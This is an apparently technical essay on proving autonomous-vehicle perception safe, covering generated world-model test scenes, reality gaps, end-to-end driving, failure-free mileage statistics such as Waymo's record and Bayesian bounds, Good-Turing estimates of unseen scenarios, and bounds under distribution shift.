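Even a large fleet records few examples of the worst situations, and nobody can stage a child running into real traffic. Developers therefore generate such scenes with a world model, a network trained on video to predict what the cameras will show next.

Elluswamy describes Tesla's world model as an inversion of the driving network. The driving network takes in images and outputs an action, while the world model takes in past images and an action and outputs the next images for all eight cameras at once. The world model can be trained on any driving, including bad driving. Engineers then connect the two networks in a loop. The driving network outputs a steering angle and an acceleration, the world model generates the resulting view, and the driving network responds to it. Because each view depends on the last action, braking too late can lead to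 a simulated crash.

Engineers at Tesla use this loop to replay old failures, such as a car passing too close to a pedestrian, and see whether a newer network leaves more room. They can also alter a recorded drive so that another car cuts across the vehicle's path. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes a Wayve model that lets users specify the vehicle's own motion, the other road users, the surroundings and the road. James (2025) reports in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* that Wayve built the model's successor, GAIA-3, specifically to evaluate driving systems.

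Waymo's world model also accepts prompts in plain language (Waymo, 2026). It builds on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos, so it can show things that no Waymo vehicle has recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex.

An engineer still has to prompt the world model for the elephant, so a prompted test set omits unanticipated cases, just as a written list does. If the model generates scenes at random instead, their frequencies reflect its training videos rather than real roads. In the formula for P(x), a world model can supply approximate samples from P(x | o), but P(o) has to come from another source.

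Waymo's driver, its simulator and the critic that looks for poor driving all derive from the same foundation model. If that model represents an object badly, the simulator could omit the object, the driver could misinterpret it and the critic could fail to flag the error. Recordings from real service reduce this risk because they do not depend on what the simulator can produce, although the critic also helps select which recordings Waymo learns from.

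Some evidence suggests that training on generated events carries over to real roads. kashyap7x, in *World Modeling for Physical AI*, describes World Engine, a system that generates cut-ins and near-misses to train a driving network. The trained network drove 200 kilometres in Shanghai without a human intervention. By the 3/n rule, that record is still compatible with an average rate of one intervention every 67 kilometres.

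### When a generated scene counts as evidence

Generated scenes need less justification in training than in testing. The developer can check the trained network on real images, so poor scenes may waste effort but need not mislead anyone about how well the network performs. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) includes such a check for lane detection. Moving between generated and real images lowered the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, by only 2 to 5 per cent.

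When generated scenes replace real ones in testing, the developer has to show that perception makes the same errors on them as it would on the real scenes. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can fail. A simulator that is easier than reality hides failures and creates false confidence, while one that is harder raises false alarms and leaves engineers working on faults that exist only in the simulator. Of the 235 studies reviewed, only 61 reported more than one family of measurements, such as sensor images together with driving behaviour. The others could hardly show whether a difference in the images changes the outcome of a test.

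Perception is the hardest part to simulate credibly. Practitioners in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said that a simulator may be good enough to test a planner but not perception, because light, shadows and sensor effects are hard to reproduce. The same problem affects the synthetic rain that filled the gap in the stop-sign detector's data. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that a stated rainfall intensity is not enough, and that developers should compare both the synthetic rain and the perception system's response to it with real conditions.

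The most direct check is to run the same network on a real scene and a simulated version of it. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) did this by recreating 53 simulated in-car scenes in a real vehicle. The results agreed for 89 per cent of the features compared.

Agreement can be high even when the failures have nothing in common. Suppose that a detector fails on 5 per cent of real scenes and 5 per cent of generated ones, but never on both members of a pair. The agreement is 90 per cent, yet the generated scenes have not revealed a single real failure. Let R be a failure on the real scene and G a failure on its generated twin. Then

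P(R) ≤ P(G) + P(R and not G)

Engineers can estimate P(G) from millions of generated scenes, but they need real scenes to estimate the last term. By the 3/n rule, showing that this term is below a given limit takes as many real scenes as testing the detector directly against that limit, so the engineers could do without the generator. For the elephant, they have no matching real scene to compare with the generated one.

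Developers therefore need a reason to expect agreement beyond the pairs they have tested. One possibility is that the network relies on the same parts of the image in the real and generated versions. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, using 96 real road images, ten image generators and three fixed networks, which estimated steering, drivable area and lane lines. For each image, they searched for a small change to the pixels that would shift the network's output by a set amount, and used the location of that change to identify which parts of the image the network relied on.

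In 426 of the 2,880 comparisons (15 per cent), the generated image ranked well on appearance and on agreement of outputs, but the network relied on different evidence. Such a network may get the generated road right because of the sky and the real one because of the lane edge, so it may not stay right on both when the scene changes. Safaei and colleagues used relative ranks, so the 15 per cent is not a failure rate, and their images come from only a few road scenes. Agreement of outputs was also poor with the basic generator, as the drivable areas that the network marked in the real and generated images overlapped by only 38 per cent on average. Retraining the generators to preserve the evidence brought no significant improvement.

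Waymo's and Wayve's world models are far more capable than these generators and may do much better. But Waymo's announcement, which includes many videos, does not compare perception errors on real and generated scenes. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating world models for safety-critical use.

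### What end-to-end driving removes

All these comparisons need an output whose errors someone can count. Tesla now uses end-to-end driving, in which a single network turns camera video into driving actions. According to Elluswamy, the network no longer explicitly perceives vehicles or road boundaries. He gives good reasons for the change. A list of objects loses information, including how uncertain each detection was, and engineers struggle to write a rule for when a car should enter the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle.

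Losing the interface between the detector and the tracker and planner is a serious problem for the safety case. A requirement to detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of frames now applies, at best, to an output that does not control the car. Salay and colleagues could derive a bound for a whole approach from single-frame errors only because they knew how the tracker and planner would respond. Without that interface, developers have to observe whole encounters. Retraining can also change everything the car does, not only the detector's error rates.

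Developers reply that they can still inspect what such a network perceives. Tesla's engineers can prompt their network for objects, traffic signs, occupied space and explanations in words, and Elluswamy believes this gives "some guarantees" about safety. Waymo keeps compact descriptions of objects and roads inside its model, and a separate onboard layer checks the model's proposed paths.

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, tested how much perception inside such a network controls the driving. In a simulator, they placed stationary obstacles 8 to 30 metres ahead of Alpamayo-1.5, a later Nvidia model, and compared each scene with an identical one without the obstacle. A simple readout of the model's internal image data distinguished the two with a score of 0.998 out of 1, yet 58.1 per cent of the planned paths ran into the obstacle. The planned distance depended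 mainly on how fast the car had been going. When the researchers turned a stopped car sideways 8 metres ahead, the share of the model's written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 per cent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

Since those images came from a simulator, the obstacles may have looked unnatural to the model. Cercola and colleagues also used scenes rebuilt from real recordings, changing them so that a car already in the scene stopped. In the 24 scenes where the model had to brake, it slowed by about 2 metres per second and still hit the car in 13. Alpamayo-1.5 is one model, and Tesla's or Waymo's may behave differently. But a safety case based only on Alpamayo-1.5's excellent internal perception would have missed the failure. Developers need to show separately that the path depends on what the network perceives, for example by adding and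 removing the hazard and measuring how the path changes.

The internal information can be useful if it influences the path. When Cercola and colleagues used the obstacle's exact position to steer planning away from it, the share of paths that hit it fell from 58.1 to 14.5 per cent. When a readout estimated the position from the model's internal data, the share fell from 65.0 to 11.7 per cent at sites new to the readout. They leave open whether the readout would reliably recognise hazards in images of a different kind, so this correction could also fail with an unfamiliar object.

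Developers can also test the whole vehicle, requiring for example that it stop for a pedestrian who appears 40 metres ahead, whatever happens inside the network. This is closer to what matters for safety than a detector's score. But showing that the vehicle meets a strict failure limit again takes hundreds of thousands of encounters without a failure. Only simulation or a very large fleet can supply that many, and developers who use simulation must again show that generated pedestrians cause the same errors as real ones. Waymo evaluates its driver over hundreds of millions of simulated miles, but writes that simulation cannot reproduce the full range of situations its vehicles meet when they drive themselves.

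## The case for counting failures in operation

Miles driven in service sample the conditions in which the vehicle has to be safe, so the developer does not have to show that test scenes resemble the road. Unmodelled inputs appear in that sample as often as they do on the road. If the fleet drives far enough and causes little harm, the developer can put an upper bound on h, the total harm per hour, without describing any of those inputs.

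Neither term of h = (1 − u) r_M + u r_U can be negative, so an upper limit on h is also an upper limit on u r_U. A count of failures also covers the whole vehicle, so it suits end-to-end systems whose perception errors nobody can count separately. The main difficulty is the number of miles needed.

### Miles without a failure

Suppose that failures occur independently, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which for small λ is almost exactly exp(−λn). After n clean miles, the developer can rule out every λ that would have made such a record unlikely. With the usual threshold of 5 per cent, the limit follows from

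exp(−λn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3/λ

This is the 3/n rule from the earlier sections, solved for n.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this reasoning to road deaths. In 2013, Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an automated vehicle does no worse, a developer needs

n = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

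without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years. If one death occurs on the way, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

It takes even longer to show that a vehicle is better than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if its true death rate were 20 per cent lower, the developer would need about 5 billion test miles, and even then would detect the difference only half the time. Testing the rates of less severe events takes far fewer miles. Reported injuries occur 77 times per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the vehicle's injury rate is no higher.

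Showing that a vehicle meets the target used so far, one harmful event in ten million hours, requires 30 million hours of driving without harm, or 750 million miles at 25 miles per hour. If one hour in 10,000 is unmodelled, the vehicle will have driven about 3,000 unmodelled hours without harm.

### What Waymo's record shows

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 test vehicles had driven about 1.3 million miles in automated mode. By the end of June 2026, the project's successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company publishes these comparisons with human drivers:

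| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, regardless of fault. The human benchmark uses police reports and mileage data for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported to police, but does not adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

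The published percentages imply about three crashes with serious injury or death, compared with 58 at the benchmark rate. With three events, the upper 95 per cent limit on the rate is about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the benchmark. This is strong evidence about h for serious injuries on these streets. It is weaker evidence about deaths, for which Waymo publishes no separate comparison because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. The total mileage is very close to 275 million, but that figure applies to an unchanged vehicle with no deaths, and its benchmark includes freeways and country roads.

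The choice of benchmark matters a great deal, because the human injury rate that Waymo uses is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that companies have an incentive to pick a favourable baseline, for example by comparing low-risk driving with an average that includes high-risk conditions. Waymo adjusts for location, which addresses much of this problem, but it lacks the data to adjust for time of day.

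The record also covers a limited environment. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance, and none of the five areas has much snow. More importantly for camera-based perception, the cars carry lidar and radar too, so their low h doesn't show how cameras alone would have performed. It also doesn't show whether unmodelled inputs were rare or the vehicles handled them well. Waymo uses the record to check its safety case after release, but uses other methods to decide on each release.

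### Adding what the developer already believes

Developers have evidence from simulation, inspection and track tests before they begin public driving, and Bayesian inference can combine it with the driving record. The assessor uses the earlier evidence to assign a probability to each possible failure rate, then updates those probabilities with the driving record. But few assessors can justify a probability for every possible rate, and when failures are rare the conclusion depends heavily on the initial probabilities.

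Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then searches all prior distributions compatible with those beliefs for the one that gives the least confidence after accounting for the driving.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) work through an example using deaths per mile. Their assessor is 90 per cent confident (θ = 0.9) that the vehicle's rate is no more than ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, a hundredth of the human rate of p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The assessor has to establish the weaker claim that the vehicle's rate is below p.

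After n miles without a death, the worst prior has only two points. It puts the 90 per cent at ε, the highest rate the belief allows, since a safer vehicle would be even more likely to produce the clean record. It puts the other 10 per cent just above p, where the vehicle fails the claim but is least likely to have revealed this by causing a death. Bayes' theorem gives

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

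The odds in favour of the claim start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95 per cent confidence. They grow by a factor of about exp((p − ε)n), so

n = ln(19/9) / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

That is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. With only 10 per cent prior confidence, the same formula gives 476 million miles, considerably more than theirs.

A single death raises the total distance required by Zhao and colleagues' formula from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. They assume that no vehicle can have a rate below 10⁻¹⁵, because tyres and engines fail too. After a death, the worst prior puts the 90 per cent at that lowest rate. A vehicle that safe would almost never have caused the death, so the death counts heavily against the claim.

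The saving therefore comes almost entirely from the prior belief, which covers the whole risk, including u r_U. An assessor who is 90 per cent confident that the rate is a hundred times better than a human's has already judged that unmodelled inputs are very rare or mostly harmless. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing such confidence on a simple safety subsystem that does not depend on machine learning, such as one that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. A camera-only vehicle probably has less scope for this, because even detecting an obstacle in an image usually takes a trained network.

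### Using early operation to justify the next stage

Even 69 million miles is too many to require before a vehicle carries its first passenger. A developer can make the more modest claim that the fleet will probably operate without a mishap for the next few months, and renew that claim as the miles accumulate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, call this process confidence bootstrapping and work out how much confidence each mishap-free period can give in the next.

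In the simplest version, the assessor has a prior confidence P₀ that the automated driving functions will never cause a mishap. If they can, they do so with an unknown probability q on each trip. After T trips without a mishap, the probability of another F clean trips is

R = [P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)ᵀ⁺ᶠ] / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)ᵀ]

The conservative answer uses whichever q makes R smallest. A large q would probably have caused a failure already, and a very small q would be unlikely to cause one in the next F trips, so the worst value is in between. With P₀ = 0.9 and F five times T, the worst q is about 0.37/T, and R is 0.94. Raising P₀ to 0.92 brings R to 0.95. The "confidence horizon" is the amount of future operation for which R meets the required confidence, in this case five times the past operation.

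With a constant fleet, two months without a failure justify 95 per cent confidence in the next ten months. A growing fleet reaches the end of that horizon sooner. If the developer adds vehicles at a constant rate from the start, one failure-free year supports confidence in only about the next year and five months. Bishop and colleagues also model a pilot of five vehicles for two years, followed by ten new vehicles a month. The horizon drops to ten months at the start of production. If the developer adds only three vehicles a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about fifteen months.

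A developer can use these results to slow the expansion before the risk grows too large. However, the calculation holds only if the vehicle and the mix of trips stay the same, and a single mishap disproves the hypothesis that the system is perfect and removes all confidence based on it. Bishop and colleagues consider perfection plausible for simple functions in places such as mines and factories, but not for consumer cars on public roads. For these cars, they offer an approximation for early operation that relies instead on confidence in a very low accident rate.

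A clean record also increases confidence only if the prior was reasonable. If the developer overestimated P₀ because nobody had thought of polished trailers, the developer may discover the error when the first vehicles harm other road users.

### When the log omits the kind of failure

Once failures occur, the quality of the records matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can miss a danger or intervene unnecessarily, but a coarse log may record only that it was wrong.

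Their assessor is 90 per cent confident beforehand that the monitor errs in no more than about one decision in nine billion, and requires 95 per cent confidence in a stated limit after the driving. As long as there are no failures, the missing detail makes no difference. Then the monitor fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, and the assessor wants to know how many more correct decisions would restore the lost confidence. The answer depends on the log and on the prior evidence:

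- If the log does not record the type of failure, it takes about 10¹⁰ decisions.
- If the log records the type, and the assessor has evidence that even a very good monitor makes both types occasionally, it takes about 10¹³.
- If the log records the type, but the assessor has evidence only for a minimum total error rate, no number is enough.

More detail thus leads to a much harsher conclusion, because a very good monitor might almost never make one of the two errors. If the failure was a missed danger, and good monitors practically never miss dangers, then this monitor is probably not good, however many correct decisions it has made. When the log omits the type of error, the calculation uses only the probability that a good monitor makes an error of either type, and this reason for doubting the monitor is lost. An assessor can therefore use the worst possible prior at every step and still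 reach a dangerously optimistic result.

If the logs don't record which of the two types each failure was, Salako and Muhammad propose that the assessor calculate the confidence for every possible division of the failures and use the lowest result. This prevents false optimism but can leave the assessor with no confidence at all, so it is better to record the type. That can be difficult because, if the monitor brakes and nothing happens, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking.

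They also test the assumption that decisions are independent. If there is some doubt about independence, confidence rises at first as correct decisions accumulate but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run without errors may then mean only that conditions stayed easy, as they might for a shuttle during a dry summer. They use illustrative numerical targets and do not model incorrect labels or convert errors per decision into harm per hour, so real logs may cause further problems.

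### New software, new cities and new seasons

The bounds so far hold only if the future resembles the past. Koopman points out that any software update or change in the environment could invalidate earlier experience. If a fleet drives four million miles a week and receives new software every week, a week without a death shows only that the current version's death rate is below 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ per mile, a bound about 70 times the human rate. Waymo pools data from all its software versions to obtain useful statistics, so its record describes the average of past versions better than the current one.

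Developers usually have reasons to believe that a new version is no worse than the old one, and Zhao and colleagues calculate how many test miles the new version needs at different levels of confidence in that belief. The old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99 per cent confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80 per cent about 170 million. The same numbers apply to an unchanged vehicle that moves from one city to another.

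Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the approach to a vehicle that has driven through a winter and now faces summer in the same city. In their example, adverse scenarios make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving. On that basis, they assume 90 per cent confidence that the vehicle fails no more often per scenario in summer than in winter. They also assume 80 per cent confidence, for each season separately, that it fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The claim is that it fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000.

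The reported confidence after 200 summer scenarios with no failures is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899. Those 1,000 winter scenarios are estimated to replace about 120 summer ones, so the old winter evidence retains some value, but much less per scenario than the new summer evidence.

The reported confidence seems too high for a worst case. The beliefs stated in the paper also permit a prior with a 10 per cent chance that the vehicle never fails in winter but fails slightly more than once in 1,000 summer scenarios. With such a prior, the two figures can be as low as about 0.83 and 0.85. The winter evidence still helps, but an assessor should check the calculation before relying on it, especially because the short paper omits the proof.

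The comparison of seasons also depends on a written list of adverse conditions, which can omit unanticipated cases. *CUBICS* (2026) replaces the single failure rate with separate rates for different situations. An assessor could reweight these rates for a new city or season. This works for situations that someone has defined. Bounds based on the distance between two distributions are meant to cover changes without listing them.

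### Estimating how much is still unseen

A driving log can also be used to estimate u, but a list of scenarios cannot. *The Voice of Optimization* (2018) traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime work on the Enigma cipher, where Turing wanted to know how likely the next word was to be one he had not yet seen.

Engineers draw n hours of driving at random and sort each into a scenario class. If N₁ classes appear exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next hour belongs to an unseen class is

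N₁ / n

Any hour in the sample could have come last. If an hour is the only one of its class, that class would then have been new, so the share of such hours, N₁/n, estimates how often new classes appear. According to *Forking* (2026), the expected value of N₁/n exactly equals the expected total probability of the unseen classes after n − 1 observations.

Suppose the shuttle company sorts 10,000 hours and finds twelve classes that appear once, among them a fallen tree, a loose horse and a boat on the road. The estimate is 12/10,000, or 0.12 per cent. If the safety case covers exactly the classes in the log, this is an estimate of u.

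The sampling error is considerable. With many rare classes, the standard error is roughly √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n, where N₂ is the number of classes seen twice. If eight classes were seen twice, the standard error is 0.05 per cent, so the true value could easily be 0.2 per cent. A guarantee that holds for every possible distribution is much weaker. The bound in *The Voice of Optimization* adds (2√2 + √3) · √(ln(3/β)/n) to the estimate, where 1 − β is the required confidence. At 95 per cent confidence, the added term is more than 9 per cent, which is too large to be useful here.

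The estimate also depends on how broadly the engineers define the classes. If they put every stationary obstacle into one class, the tree, the horse and the boat are no longer separate classes, and the estimate falls to 0.09 per cent. If they also divide classes by colour, weather, road and light, nearly every hour becomes a class of its own and the estimate approaches 100 per cent. A useful class is narrow enough that engineers can learn about all its members by testing some of them, but the polished trailer shows how hard that is to judge in advance.

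*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method from conditions that never appear in the data to those that appear too rarely to support a reliability claim. This suits a safety case better, because a single encounter with a loose horse without a failure is little evidence that the vehicle can handle horses.

Measuring u precisely does not establish r_U. A million hours of driving would be enough to measure a u of one in 10,000 fairly well. With that u, the example in the first section required r_U to be below one harmful event in 2,000 unmodelled hours. To show this by counting, the developer needs 6,000 unmodelled hours without harm, which means the fleet must drive 60 million hours.

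### Surprises that rarely repeat

Many developers test-drive a vehicle until something goes wrong, fix the cause and resume testing. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that this approach may never produce a safe vehicle if the real world contains very many different surprises, each extremely rare.

A vehicle might meet a dangerous surprise once in 10,000 hours because there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in a million hours, or because there are a million kinds, each occurring once in ten billion hours. After ten million hours, the fleet would have met about 1,000 surprises in either case. If engineers had fixed every kind they saw, hardly any danger would remain in the first case, because they would almost certainly have seen all 100 kinds. In the second case, nearly all 1,000 surprises would have been of different kinds, so 99.9 per cent of the danger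 would remain.

The Good-Turing estimate can distinguish the two worlds because almost no kind of failure appears exactly once in the first, while nearly every kind does in the second. A developer who keeps finding new kinds of failure at the same rate therefore has good reason to doubt that more fixing will help. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) makes this objection to the search for unknown scenarios under ISO 21448. With a heavy tail, finding enough of these scenarios may be too expensive, even if all the evidence about known hazards looks good.

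It remains uncertain how heavy the tail is for camera perception. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* that one long-tailed formula fits the variation in both human and automated driving. Their result concerns how vehicles move, so it is only indirect evidence about strange objects.

A heavy tail does not invalidate the count. Rare surprises contribute to h in proportion to their frequency, whether they are of 100 kinds or a million, and a vehicle that handles most unfamiliar scenes safely will have a good record in either case. The count is more vulnerable to surprises that affect many vehicles at once. If a power cut darkens every traffic light in a city, a thousand cars meet the same unfamiliar condition in the same hour. Their miles are then far from independent, and a fleet with hundreds of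 millions of miles without a failure may never have driven through such an hour.

### Adversaries do not sample at random

The failure-free bound applies to deliberate attacks only while attackers keep behaving as they did during the count. Suppose a fleet has driven 271 million miles without meeting an effective adversarial object. The 3/n rule puts the rate of such encounters below about one in 90 million miles. If someone then publishes a pattern that makes the detector miss a stationary car, and others print it, the rate can rise within days, and the earlier miles do not limit how far.

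An attacker can also choose where a miss would do the most harm, try several objects and reuse the most effective one. Cars with the same software may all fail in the same way, so one successful object threatens the whole fleet. Driving records show how often people have attacked vehicles so far, but developers have to build the objects and drive towards them to find out what an attack would do.

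## The case for mathematical bounds under distribution shift

A good driving record from one winter is weak evidence about the next unless someone can state how much the two may differ. To calculate a mathematical bound, the developer measures a failure rate in testing, assumes a maximum distance between the distributions of test and road conditions, and works out the highest failure rate possible within that distance. The developer does not have to list what might change, because the same bound covers fog, new paint colours and fallen trees, as long as together they shift the distribution by no more than the assumed amount. Supporters hope to use such bounds to limit u r_U without hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

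### The simplest bound

Let P be the distribution of driving hours in testing and Q the distribution on the road. Every hour x has a loss ℓ(x) between 0 and 1. If the loss is 1 for an hour with a harmful failure and 0 for any other hour, the expected loss is the failure rate. The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It equals the sum of Q(x) − P(x) over all hours that are more likely on the road than in testing. Therefore

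E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ] = Σ ℓ(x) (Q(x) − P(x)) ≤ TV(P, Q)

because hours that are less likely on the road can only lower the sum, and the others count at most in full.

Suppose that testing supports a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and the distance is 0.001. The failure rate on the road is then at most

10⁻⁶ + 10⁻³ = 0.001001

or about one failure in 1,000 hours. That is a thousand times weaker than the test result, and nearly all of it comes from the distance. Making the vehicle a hundred times safer in testing would barely change the bound.

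Without further assumptions, the bound can hardly be tighter. If one road hour in 1,000 is unlike anything in the tests and the vehicle fails in all of those hours, the distance is 0.001 and the failure rate is almost exactly 0.001. In general, if a share u of road hours is unlike anything in the tests, the distance is u and the bound is r_M + u, which is nearly the same as setting r_U to 1 in the risk formula.

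The distance between two distributions also depends on whether the unit is a frame or an hour of driving. Developers often test on single frames, and a distance that is small for frames can be large for hours. If one frame in 1,000 is of a new kind and such frames occur at random, almost every hour of 36,000 frames contains some. The distance for hours is then close to 1, and the bound is useless.

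### Sharper bounds need more assumptions

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance H instead, defined by

H² = 1 − Σ √(P(x) Q(x))

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For a tested failure rate ε and a distance of at most ρ, their bound simplifies to

failure rate on the road ≤ (√(ε(1 − s)) + √(s(1 − ε)))², with s = ρ²(2 − ρ²)

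With ε = 10⁻⁶ and ρ = 0.001, the result is about 6 × 10⁻⁶. This is some 170 times smaller than the total variation bound, but the two aren't directly comparable because the distances are on different scales. If a share u of road hours is of a new kind, s equals u, and a Hellinger distance of 0.001 allows only two new hours in a million. With one new hour in 1,000, as before, the bound is 0.00106, slightly worse than the total variation bound.

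The Hellinger bound is more useful when road driving involves the same conditions as the tests but in different proportions. Suppose 10 per cent of test hours and 12 per cent of road hours are foggy, nothing else differs, and the tested failure rate is again 10⁻⁶.

| What the developer assumes | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Total variation distance of at most 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Hellinger distance of at most 0.023 | 0.0011 |
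| No kind of hour is more than 1.2 times as common as in testing | 0.0000012 |

All three assumptions are true in this example, but the last is by far the strongest. It rules out any kind of hour that never appears in testing, because that kind would be infinitely more common on the road than in the tests.

Weber and colleagues' method needs no knowledge of a network's internals, so it works for large networks. They calculated bounds for EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection. For two smaller data sets, they generated 100,000 random changes in the mix of classes, some of which included classes the network had never seen. The measured errors stayed within the bounds, usually by a clear margin. None of the data came from driving. The bounds apply to changes in a whole distribution, whereas certificates for a rotated image or one with a sticker on it cover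 changes to a single input.

Total variation and Hellinger distance both ignore how similar two images are. If every road image were slightly darker than every test image, both distances could be 1, although a good detector might hardly notice. The Wasserstein distance W is the smallest average change that would turn the test images into the road images. If the loss rises by at most L for each unit of change, then

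E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_P[ℓ] + L · W(P, Q)

This bound can cover new images if they are close to tested ones. But a harmful failure makes the loss jump from 0 to 1, so the developer needs a smoother measure of failure and a value for L. Weber and colleagues note that calculating such a constant exactly is intractable for common networks, and that earlier Wasserstein bounds often become useless for large ones. Distance in pixels is also a poor guide to danger, because light fog changes every pixel in an image while a distant pedestrian may occupy only a few dozen.

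Developers can use the same mathematics in training. In distributionally robust optimisation, they minimise the worst-case loss over all distributions within a given distance of the training distribution, rather than the average loss on the training data. This can make a network less sensitive to shifts within that distance, but developers still have to choose the distance.

### Conformal prediction

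A planner needs a margin of error for each estimate, such as the distance to the car ahead. Conformal prediction sets this margin using N calibration images for which engineers know the true distance. They calculate the error on each image, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and use the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin. With 99 images and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest error.

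If the next image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the error stays within the margin with a probability of at least 1 − α. This holds for any network, however inaccurate. But a margin that fails at most once in a million images requires at least 999,999 calibration images. The guarantee is an average over all images, so if polished trailers are rare, the margin could be too small for every one of them.

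Under a shift, the probability of staying within the margin falls by at most the total variation distance. With α = 10⁻⁶ and a distance of 0.001, that again permits about one failure in 1,000. Engineers can reduce this loss by weighting each calibration image by how much more common its kind is on the road than in the calibration set. This works for the change from 10 to 12 per cent fog, but weighting cannot make up for an object missing from the calibration set. Other versions widen the margin after each miss. They need to learn the true distance to the object soon afterwards, and they control only the long-run share of misses, so they don't protect against an error the first time a vehicle meets a strange trailer.

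In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) apply conformal prediction to systems that steer directly from images. Their predictor uses recent camera frames to estimate the probability that a vehicle will still be safe a set number of frames later. They tested it on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and a physical Donkey Car (a small model car with a camera). The bounds on the error in the predicted probability were meant to hold in 95 per cent of cases, and they held in 96.2, 96.1 and 98.5 per cent. The average bound was 0.09 for the racing car and 0.06 for the Donkey Car, so if the racing car's predicted chance of staying on the track is 90 per cent, the true chance could be 81 per cent.

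These guarantees require independent samples from one distribution, and they concern averages over groups of predictions in a fixed data set. Mao and colleagues also used strongly shifted images to test the component that labels predicted images as safe or unsafe. For the racing car, the share of unsafe images it labelled safe rose from 0.4 to 53 per cent. Adapting the network to each image during operation, without labels, reduced this to 7 per cent, but no proof covers that step. For unfamiliar journeys, Mao and colleagues rely on the predictor becoming less certain and the intervals wider. However, the interval width for each range of predicted probabilities is fixed in advance, so a confident mistake in an unfamiliar scene can still get a narrow interval.

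### Perception contracts

All the bounds so far treat perception errors alike wherever the vehicle is, but an error of ten metres may be harmless on an empty road and fatal just behind a stationary car. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois has therefore developed perception contracts, which state how large an error may be in each situation. The appeal, as the roboticist Luca Carlone puts it in Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, is that "you don't need perfect perception."

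The vehicle in the earlier braking example needs about 25 metres to stop, including the delay before the brakes take effect. Allowing for the gap between frames, it has to detect a stationary car by the time it is about 26 metres away. Suppose the planner brakes to a stop as soon as the estimated distance is 35 metres or less. At a true distance of 60 metres, any overestimate is harmless. At 26 metres, missing the car or overestimating its distance by more than nine metres could cause a crash. The contract therefore permits almost any error when the car is far away but strictly limits the error when it is near.

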